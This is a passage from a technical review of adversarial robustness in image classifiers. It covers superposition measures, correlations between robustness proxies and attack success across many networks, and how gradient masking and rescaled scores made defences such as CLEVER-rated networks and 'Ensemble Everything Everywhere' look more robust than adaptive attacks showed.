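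If four entries have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives effective features per unit, and Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a value above 1. On toy models with known weights, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

Neither the effective count nor reconstruction error uses the angles between features. Reconstruction error depends on how well a limited number of entries can describe each input, while the effective count depends on how many entries share the activity over a whole dataset. A network could use a small set of perpendicular features for each image, with the set differing between images, and would then have a low reconstruction error and a high effective count.

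Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, which follows from the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. They trained several kinds of network with PGD on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes and the network width. The effective number of features sometimes rose as robustness improved. It reached up to twice its original value in two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features than narrower ones.

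Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is simple relative to the network's capacity, and adversarial training adds features that help with defence. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is small, and adversarial training leaves fewer features. Both regimes can appear in one network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. When they cut the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the later layers disappeared.

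The regimes could reconcile these results with those of Gorton and Lewis. A ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes on ImageNet but only ten on CIFAR-10, so ImageNet might fall in the scarcity regime and CIFAR-10 partly in the abundance regime. This is only a possibility, because neither paper applies both measures to the same networks.

Bereska and colleagues also leave some patterns unexplained. In some three-class tasks, mild adversarial training raised the effective feature count and stronger training lowered it, so more robust networks don't always have fewer effective features. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean that the features overlap more. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since the absolute count depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder.

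### Does interference predict robust accuracy?

Stevinson and colleagues moved closer to ordinary image classification by training vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The weights that produce the scores give each class a direction, so the researchers could measure how much these directions overlap without using a sparse autoencoder.

For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class score. They compared this pattern with the one predicted by the angles between the class directions, leaving out the original class and the new one. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

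The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Average overlap is the mean absolute cosine between class directions, and accuracies are percentages. PGD attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The corrupted images had ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation with predicted pattern | Clean | PGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
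| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

Interference predicts the pattern of an attack very well in the narrowest network and poorly in the widest. The setup accounts for some of this correlation. With two dimensions, an attack can only move the hidden activations within a plane, and it has to move them away from the original class and towards the new one. The directions of the other eight classes then largely determine how the attack affects them. With ten dimensions, an attack can change the label in the same way by many more routes.

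Overlap between features doesn't predict robust accuracy in these networks. Average overlap falls by four fifths from the first row to the last, but accuracy under PGD rises by only 2.3 points. Clean accuracy rises by 31.5 points over the same range, so the small gain in robust accuracy may come from better classification in general. As a share of clean accuracy, robust accuracy falls from 20% to about 15%.

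Stevinson and colleagues read the table differently. They conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stays low. That is fair, but the flat PGD column is equally evidence against overlap in the last layer as the main cause. The attack may also be too strong to reveal a difference between the networks, since it fools every one of them on most images. A smaller perturbation budget might reveal one.

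Stevinson and colleagues' ResNet-50s would have allowed a cleaner test of whether reducing overlap improves robustness. On CIFAR-10, average overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.12 as the bottleneck widened, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%. The researchers report these networks' attack patterns but not their robust accuracy.

They also found that a network can crowd its features together without a built-in bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, cut the number of dimensions a vision transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Again, this shows that interference shapes the attack, not how often it succeeds.

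### The objection from deep, narrow networks

If crowded layers make a network vulnerable, deep networks with narrow layers should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Critics of the superposition explanation point out that Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022.

Narrow layers need not be more crowded than wide ones. If two networks learn the same features and have the same number of units, they might have similar amounts of superposition. For example, if two networks each represent 2,000 features with 1,000 units, one could have ten layers of 100 units that represent 200 features each, and the other could have two layers of 500 units that represent 1,000 features each. Both would have two features per unit.

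The critics answer that every layer may have to pass on the same information about an image. If each layer in the example needed the same 500 features, the narrow layers would hold five features per unit and the wide ones only one. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how features are distributed over the layers, which the comparison of robustness doesn't show. Changing the depth of a network also affects much besides crowding, so the result of Huang and colleagues is weak evidence either way.

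### Reducing overlap at fixed capacity

The experiments so far change overlap together with something else. Gorton and Lewis changed the data, Stevinson and colleagues changed the layer's width or the number of classes, and adversarial training can remove features as well as rearrange them. Shi and colleagues note in their September 2026 survey that it has not yet been tested whether reducing overlap at fixed capacity improves robustness while preserving task performance.

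A test of how feature overlap affects robustness would compare networks of the same width, trained on the same data, with and without a penalty on overlap. The networks would need similar clean accuracy, and the test would need a separate measurement of their features and a strong attack such as AutoAttack. Bereska and colleagues suggest a related experiment that limits superposition through the architecture and measures the change in robustness.

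Geometry limits how much such a penalty could achieve. In the earlier illustration, the 100 features already have the lowest average overlap possible in 20 dimensions, so a penalty could lower the average amplification only by shrinking or removing some of them. Accuracy will fall if those features matter for the task. Removing weak, fragile features may itself make the network more robust, and the experiment would have to separate that effect from the effect of reducing overlap. A real layer might arrange its features less efficiently, which would leave room to spread them out without losing any.

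## Correlations between proxies and robustness across many networks

Most of the experiments so far change one property of a network and then attack it. Another way to judge a proxy is to train many networks in different ways and check whether those that score better on it are harder to attack. The main study of this kind, by Kim and colleagues, covers 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

### How the networks differed

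Kim and colleagues varied eight training choices: the architecture (three sizes of ResNet), the training method (ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES or MART), the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10), the batch size (four values), the optimiser, and whether to use data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. One of the two optimisers, adversarial weight perturbation, also disturbs the weights during training so that the network learns to tolerate such changes. Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, which leaves 1,344 combinations.

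The researchers attacked every network with ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They mainly studied the robust generalisation gap, the drop in robust accuracy from training images to test images, which ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly but at most 65% of the attacked test images.

### Five families of measure

Kim and colleagues calculated their measures on the training images and sorted them into five families.

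Weight norms measure the size of the weights. One is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where a layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Margins describe how clearly the correct class wins. The probability margin is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the likeliest wrong one. If a network gives a cat 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the margin is 0.5. Boundary thickness is a related measure. It follows a straight line from an image x to an attacked version x* with a different label, and finds the share s of the line on which the original class leads the new one by between 0 and 0.75:

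$$\text{thickness}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,s\,\|x-x^*\|_2\,\big]$$

If x* is a distance of 1 away and s is 0.3, the thickness is 0.3. A network that switches abruptly from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog" has a thin boundary.

Smoothness describes how much the outputs move when the image does. The local Lipschitz estimate uses PGD to search for the largest ratio between the two changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x-x^*\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x^*)\|_1}{\|x-x^*\|_\infty}\Big]$$

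A perturbation of 0.03 that changes the outputs by a total of 0.6 gives a ratio of 20. Lower values mean a smoother network.

Flatness concerns changes to the weights instead of the image. Estimated sharpness, for example, is the largest rise in the loss that a small change v to the weights can cause:

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le 0.1}L(\theta+v)-L(\theta)$$

The last two measures are gradient norms. The input-gradient norm is the average ℓ2 length of the input gradient, and the other is the same average for the gradient with respect to the weights.

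Some of these measures save no computation. Boundary thickness, the local Lipschitz estimate and any margin on attacked images all require running an attack.

### Rank correlations with the gap and with robust accuracy

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares the networks two at a time:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five networks make ten pairs. If the network with the higher measure has the larger gap in eight pairs and the smaller gap in the other two, τ is 0.6. The table gives τ for six of the measures. The middle column leaves out networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images was above 1.5. These networks had mostly failed to learn to resist the attack.

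| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, networks that fit attacked training images | Test robust accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |

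The gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images can be small because a network fails on every attacked image. A far more robust network, with 100% robust accuracy on training images and 55% on test images, has a gap of 45 points.

This explains the unexpected sign of the correlation between the local Lipschitz estimate and the gap. Across all networks, smoother ones tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation disappears if we exclude the networks that never learned to resist the attack. The estimate's correlation with test robust accuracy is −0.40, so smoother networks tended to be more robust.

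The same explanation doesn't work for the input gradient, because its correlation with the gap gets stronger in the middle column. Memorisation is a likelier cause. A network that has memorised its training images assigns their labels probabilities close to 1, which makes its gradients on those images small, and memorising also widens the gap. Memorisation is probably not the only cause, since Kim and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.35 among networks with nearly equal loss on attacked training images. Smaller gradients go with higher test robust accuracy, but the correlation is weak, at −0.17.

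The high figure for the margin on attacked images follows partly from how the gap is defined. A network with large margins on attacked training images has high robust accuracy on those images, and that accuracy is the first term of the gap. Larger margins also went with higher test robust accuracy, but only up to a point. Kim and colleagues found the best test results where the average cross-entropy on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, and networks with lower values tended to overfit.

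Test robust accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap. Kim and colleagues ran linear regressions that combined each measure with the cross-entropy on attacked training images. These regressions explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap. Similar regressions explained 4% to 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy, and the one that used the input-gradient norm explained 9%.

### Spread across settings and Simpson's paradox

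A single τ for all 1,344 networks hides large differences between settings. Following an earlier study of ordinary generalisation, Kim and colleagues varied one training choice at a time, kept the other seven fixed, and calculated τ within each small group of networks. For the input-gradient norm and the gap, the average τ ranged from −0.29 when the training method varied to −0.62 when the number of attack steps varied, with standard deviations from 0.36 to 0.78. For boundary thickness, the averages were between −0.17 and 0.07, with standard deviations of up to 1.00.

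Some of this spread arises because the number of attack steps has only two options, so each group is a single pair of networks and its τ can only be 1 or −1. An average of −0.62 therefore means that the network with the larger gradient had the smaller gap in 81% of pairs, which is fairly consistent despite the standard deviation of 0.78.

Pooling the networks causes a different problem, called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose three networks trained by method A have boundary thicknesses of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 12, 11 and 10 points. Three networks trained by method B have thicknesses of 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 42, 41 and 40. In all three pairs of networks within each method, the network with the thicker boundary has the smaller gap, so τ is −1. Pooling keeps these six pairs and adds nine pairs across methods, and in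 all nine the network with the thicker boundary has the larger gap. The pooled τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2, which has the opposite sign to τ within each method.

To correct for this, Kim and colleagues hold one choice fixed and let the other seven vary. For instance, they calculate τ among the networks that share a training method, then average over the methods. In the example, this gives −1.

In the real data, fixing the architecture most clearly improves the product of Frobenius norms, raising its correlation with the gap from 0.18 to 0.37. The logarithm of the product is roughly 50 to 100 for the smallest architecture and 140 to 200 for a larger one, so a comparison across architectures mostly reflects network size. Boundary thickness correlates strongly with the gap among networks trained adversarially with PGD, but not among the others. The original comparisons of boundary thickness included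 only PGD-trained networks, which may be why it looked more general than it is.

Holding the training method constant is only a partial correction, because seven other choices still vary and any of them could produce the same paradox. For example, it moves the average correlation for boundary thickness only from −0.02 to −0.17, whereas leaving out the networks that didn't fit their attacked training images moves it to −0.50.

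### Ten-step PGD and the RobustBench check

Ten-step PGD is a weak test for some of these networks, because training used a one-step attack in 576 of the 1,344 combinations, and this can mask gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network trained with a one-step method that scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, which gives an idea of the possible error.

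Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all the networks would take at least a year on six graphics processors, so they ran it on 30 RobustBench networks instead. The gaps measured with the two attacks lay almost on a straight line, with two exceptions. This is reassuring about the networks on the leaderboard, but RobustBench screens out defences that obstruct gradients, so the check provides little evidence about the 576 networks trained on one-step attacks.

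In a repeat of the main analysis on more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the input-gradient norm and the average margins correlated with the gap on all three datasets, with an absolute τ of at least 0.25. Path norm, a weight norm that sums a network's outputs after squaring every weight, had an overall correlation of only 0.09 on CIFAR-100 but 0.55 among networks with the same architecture.

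Croce and colleagues compared local Lipschitz constants with AutoAttack accuracy for the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks. Among networks with the same architecture, the ordinarily trained one was the least smooth at every layer, and the robust ones all had constants of the same order of magnitude. The measure therefore easily distinguishes robust networks from ordinary ones, but it may be of little use for ranking the robust ones.

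### Flatness of the robust loss

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, report a much stronger correlation. They measured how far the loss on attacked images rises when the weights change at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

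The random change ν can be up to half as long as each layer's weights, and a lower value of the measure means a flatter network. Because ν grows with the weights, rescaling them hardly changes the measure. Doubling a network's convolutional weights, which batch normalisation cancels out, changed it from 1.21 to 1.27. The same doubling reduced an older indicator of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, from 1,990 to 505.

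Stutz and colleagues report results for 74 of their own CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all with the same architecture and some form of adversarial training. Their flatness measure, which uses random changes to the weights, had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. The correlation fell to 0.54 when they searched for the worst change to the weights instead, and to 0.27 when they measured flatness on clean images.

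Unlike robust accuracy, robust loss also depends on how confident a network is in its wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain, lowered the robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12 at its strongest setting and nearly halved the flatness measure. But accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 37.2% to 38.8%.

The flatness measure roughly tracks AutoAttack accuracy. Among 19 selected training methods, it averaged 0.40 for networks with robust accuracy above 43%, 0.69 for those between 40% and 43%, and 1.21 for those below 40%. But these networks were trained without early stopping, so they differ mainly in how much they overfitted. With early stopping, the same three groups had average robust accuracies of 46.4%, 44.0% and 45.6%. Flatness at the end of training seems to indicate how much robustness a network lost through overfitting, more than how robust the method could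 have made it.

Stutz and colleagues also tested eight RobustBench networks and found that they were generally flatter and more robust than their own. Among those eight, though, the sharper networks tended to be more robust, with a τ of 0.46 between the flatness measure and AutoAttack accuracy in the published figures. The most robust, at 59.2%, was also the sharpest. Eight networks with different architectures and training data are weak evidence, but they show how Simpson's paradox can arise in practice.

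Kim and colleagues included the same measure in their study, which covered a wider variety of training methods. They found a correlation of −0.42 with test robust accuracy, which has the same sign as the correlation Stutz and colleagues found but is much weaker.

### Effective dimensionality

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, propose a measure of how many directions in weight space matter to a network. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights:

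$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

where z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. With z = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1, the effective dimensionality is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, or about 2.

The experiments covered 19 architectures on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about a dozen networks on ImageNet, using PGD and AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Networks with lower effective dimensionality generally kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under attack. The main exceptions were the VGG networks on CIFAR and the ResNets on ImageNet, where only three families were tested.

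The AutoAttack results are hard to interpret. Khachaturov and Mullins counted a network as correct if the right class was among its top five answers, but AutoAttack stops as soon as the right class is no longer first. A network could therefore misclassify every attacked image and still score well. *Beyond Accuracy* found that nearly all networks without adversarial training fall below 10% under AutoAttack, so the usual top-one accuracy would have left few differences to rank.

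In another experiment, Khachaturov and Mullins compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the three architectures that Kim and colleagues used. Adversarial weight perturbation lowered effective dimensionality by 19–24%, and adding extra data increased the reduction to 29–31%. After they removed outliers, effective dimensionality explained at least 73% of the variation in relative accuracy under attack. But these training methods could change both quantities independently, and they say their results don't establish a causal relationship.

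### Scores compared with AutoAttack accuracy

A few studies compare an attack-free score with AutoAttack accuracy directly. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) averages the network's probability margin over artificially generated images, counting wrong answers as zero, and multiplies the result by √(π/2). The score needs only one forward pass per image and took 800 to 2,000 times less computation than AutoAttack.

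One study compared a proxy for robustness with accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, using Spearman's rank correlation (the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks).

| Comparison | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack accuracy on the real test images | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack accuracy on the same generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |

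The impressive-looking calibrated figures depend on an attack. Li and colleagues attacked each network and rescaled its outputs so that the scores would rank the networks as the attack did. Only the uncalibrated score tests an attack-free proxy, and it does worst on the images from which it was calculated.

Li and colleagues also helped the correlation by leaving out every network with a robust accuracy of zero. An ordinary network that gives the correct class nearly all the probability would score close to the maximum of 1.25, although attacks at this budget fool it almost every time. Such a high score also casts doubt on their description of the score as a certified lower bound on the perturbation needed to change an answer. A follow-up, *GF-Score* (2026), calculates the score separately for each class in the same 17 networks and finds large differences between classes that don't show in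 the average.

Other proxies have had mixed results:

- *RDI* (2025) proposes a score based on the statistics of a network's features. It reports that an older score, ROBY, which compares distances within and between classes, tracks accuracy under attack poorly.
- *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) asks whether networks that resemble human vision are harder to attack. Average resemblance correlated only weakly with robust accuracy. Individual benchmarks varied widely, and some of their correlations changed considerably with the attack budget.
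- *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) tests 15 quick scores that researchers use to choose an architecture before training. Scores based on the Jacobian were among the best predictors of accuracy under attack, but especially for a one-step attack, which is the weakest test.

### Using a correlated measure as a training objective

Correlations are most useful for choosing among existing networks trained in similar ways. Kim and colleagues combined four measures to predict the order of the gaps, with an average τ of 0.82 in cross-validation, compared with 0.72 for the best single measure. Three of the four measures need attacked images, so the prediction still requires running an attack.

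Correlations across many networks are a poor guide for someone who plans to optimise a measure, because in most of these networks the measure changed as a side effect of some other choice, such as using extra data. Penalising sharpness would not bring the benefits of the extra data.

Adversarial weight perturbation is closer to a real test because it trains for flatness. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the flatness measure, where lower means flatter, from 1.21 to 0.35 and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 37.2% to 45.7%. Early stopping alone raised the ordinary adversarially trained network to 45.4%, and combining it with weight perturbation gave 46.4%. Training for flatness therefore prevented overfitting but added only one point to what early stopping achieved. Stricter weight clipping, which puts a lower cap on the size of each weight, made the networks more robust but less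 flat by the average-case measure.

None of the 1,344 networks used a gradient penalty, so the weak correlation of −0.17 between the input-gradient norm and test robust accuracy is not evidence against the gradient penalty that came within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet.

An optimiser can also change a measure in ways that ordinary training rarely does. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a proxy that depends on the size of the last layer's weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the class scores equally, so the network's probabilities are unchanged, but the proxy can grow without limit. Even the standard ways of removing this freedom, such as setting one class's weights to zero, double the proxy on average compared with centring the weights around their mean.

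Last-layer weights can differ without changing a network's predictions. Among networks from one training recipe, this may weaken a correlation only slightly, because the recipe keeps the weights in a similar range. It matters more when the proxy is used as a training objective. In 45 paired tests, Opazo took networks with identical predictions but different last-layer weights and trained each pair for one step with the proxy as a penalty. The paired networks' predictions diverged, but not when the penalty used the centred weights, which are the same for both networks in a pair.

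## How a proxy can improve while attacks still succeed

An attack succeeds when an allowed perturbation moves an image across the decision boundary. A proxy measures something else, such as how steeply the loss rises, and training can improve that measurement without moving the boundary. Training may only rescale the class scores or make the gradients uninformative. The proxy may also measure only the area immediately around the image, be an average that hides the failures, or capture one weakness but miss another that is easier to exploit.

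### Rescaled scores

Take a network with two classes, and let m be its margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its gradient is

$$\|\nabla_x L\|=\frac{\|\nabla_x m\|}{1+e^{m}}$$

If the margin is 4 and its gradient has a norm of 10, the loss gradient has a norm of 10/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.18. Multiplying all the scores by 5 raises the margin to 20 and its gradient norm to 50, and the loss gradient's norm falls to about 0.0000001. A proxy based on the loss gradient has improved more than a millionfold. But the first-order distance to the boundary is still 0.4, since 4/10 = 20/50. The network gives every image the same label as before, so the same perturbations still succeed.

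Scores can grow like this unintentionally. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that minimising the usual cross-entropy loss enlarges them. The paper suggests that keeping scores finite might improve robustness, but dividing every score by 5 doesn't move the decision boundary any more than multiplying does.

A change of scale could also explain some claims of robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to untargeted gradient-based attacks after training at a high temperature, which means dividing the scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities. At a high temperature, a network has to learn larger scores to be equally confident. Large scores can cause attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient to fail, so this result alone doesn't show that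 the decision boundary moved.

A quantity that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores reveals the problem. A proxy can use the margin divided by the norm of its gradient, and an attack can use the ratio loss in AutoAttack. Varying the scale also works. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. They got a much more accurate estimate of its robustness just by dividing its scores by a constant.

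### Vanishing gradients in ballot classifiers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this failure in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The task is easy, and some of the networks become extremely confident.

A ResNet-20 gave the two classes scores of 49.2 and −48.6 for one filled-in mark. The probability of the wrong class is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

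The table gives the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-20s under Auto-PGD. One was trained on clearly blank and filled bubbles, and the other on ambiguous marks as well. The score-difference loss is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class, without converting the scores to probabilities.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, score difference | Ambiguous marks added, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks added, score difference |
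|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 30.4 | 0 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 92.1 | 64.7 | 0 |
| 255/255 | 100 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 is effectively no limit, so 100% accuracy there can only mean that the attack failed. The network trained with ambiguous marks also appears to get more robust as the budget grows. Running the attack at 255/255 is enough to reveal both failures. Masking doesn't explain all of the measured robustness, though, because at 8/255 the network trained on clear marks withstood the better attack as well.

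### CLEVER and the staircase

Some proxies estimate the distance to the boundary directly, which removes the problem of scale. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed one called CLEVER. For a given wrong class, it is

$$\min\left(\frac{m(x)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le R}\|\nabla m(x')\|_*},\;R\right)$$

where m is the margin over that class and R is the radius of the region examined. If the margin is 4 and the gradient norm never exceeds 16 in the region, no perturbation smaller than 0.25 can make the wrong class win. This would be a certificate if anyone could compute the maximum. Weng and colleagues estimate it instead. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points, record the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the 500 values. That limit serves as the estimated maximum.

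Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a counterexample. Put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network, so that it rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil 255\,x\rceil}{255}$$

Rounding the pixel values of an input hardly changes the image, so the network stays about as vulnerable as before. But rounding is a step function, which is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. The sampled gradients are therefore all zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust, as if its output were constant.

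The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows. The ramps can be made so narrow that the chance of sampling one is as small as desired. Rounding in a computer can have a similar effect, and CLEVER does not detect it.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that the score is meant for designers, who know what their network contains and can calculate the gradient as if the staircase were not there. The paper tested this on an ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients, and neither raised the score. For the most likely wrong class, the average was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression. This answers the staircase example, but only helps someone who already knows where the gradient disappears.

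In a less artificial example from the original CLEVER results, Weng and colleagues tested a digit classifier with bounded ReLU, an activation function that caps each unit's output. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for attacks aimed at the least likely class.

| Network | CLEVER score | Distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.257 | 2.377 |
| Bounded ReLU | 3.312 | 2.349 |

Bounded ReLU raised the score by a factor of 2.6, while the distance the attack needed fell slightly. The score is also higher than the attack distance, which is impossible for a true lower bound. A capped unit has zero slope above its cap, so the random points may have missed the steep regions. Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that the defence worked, but the attack distances don't support that in the ℓ2 norm.

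### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence with several apparent signs of robustness. The paper started from the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

Their network receives four copies of each image together, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. A separate linear classifier makes a prediction from each of many hidden layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses each class's third-highest score across the layers.

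Suppose five layers all give "dog" a score of 3, and an attacker pushes the "car" scores to 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21. Leaving out the adjustments, the average is higher for "car" (5 to 3), but the third-highest score is higher for "dog" (3 to 1). Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted an "anti-Goodhart ensemble", a reference to Goodhart's law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

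They also found that when an attack fooled the last layer, most earlier layers still recognised the original class. But the attack targeted only the last layer, so we can infer little from this result about an attack on all the layers together.

The gradients were perceptually aligned without being trained to be. Starting from a blank image and raising the score for "cat" produced cat-like features. Without adversarial training, the best version scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the AutoAttack variant for randomised networks, at 8/255. The best leaderboard figures were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The 71.88% figure comes from 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points.

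Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The team, which included AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. The released code gives somewhat lower accuracies than the best version in the original paper. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

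| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD images made without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Best adaptive attacks combined | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Robust accuracy therefore fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The fourth row is the biggest clue. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the full defence on the resulting images. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these images should have done less damage than a direct attack, but they did much more. The gradient is a poor guide for a direct attack because the layer that supplies the third-highest score keeps changing as the image changes.

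Two existing tests would have exposed the masking. The first plots the loss around an image. The plot showed tall spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed or averaged out the randomness. The second test retrains the final layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. An adequate attack should always find one, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

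These figures come from a corrected report. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues claimed to have reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but their code measured the perturbation budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so a perturbation could reach 80/255 after ten rounds. Fort (2025) documented the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it, and they now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

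Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, under attacks that stayed within the perturbation budget. As with any attack, this result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is far below the original 48%. Fort's other argument is that some successful attacks fool people too. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly labelled an attacked image of a house "road" and one of the sea "mountain", but two images are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the perturbations look meaningful, but others don't.

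The defence kept a little robustness, with a robust accuracy of 11% to 14%, compared with about zero for an undefended network. But its gradients were strongly aligned, so alignment was a poor guide to how robust it was.

### Measuring too close to the image

A gradient can be accurate at the image and still miss what happens a short distance away. In their second CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues derive a safe distance that takes account of curvature. If the margin is m, its gradient at the image has ℓ2 norm b, and its curvature nowhere exceeds a, then no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

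$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2am}}{a}$$

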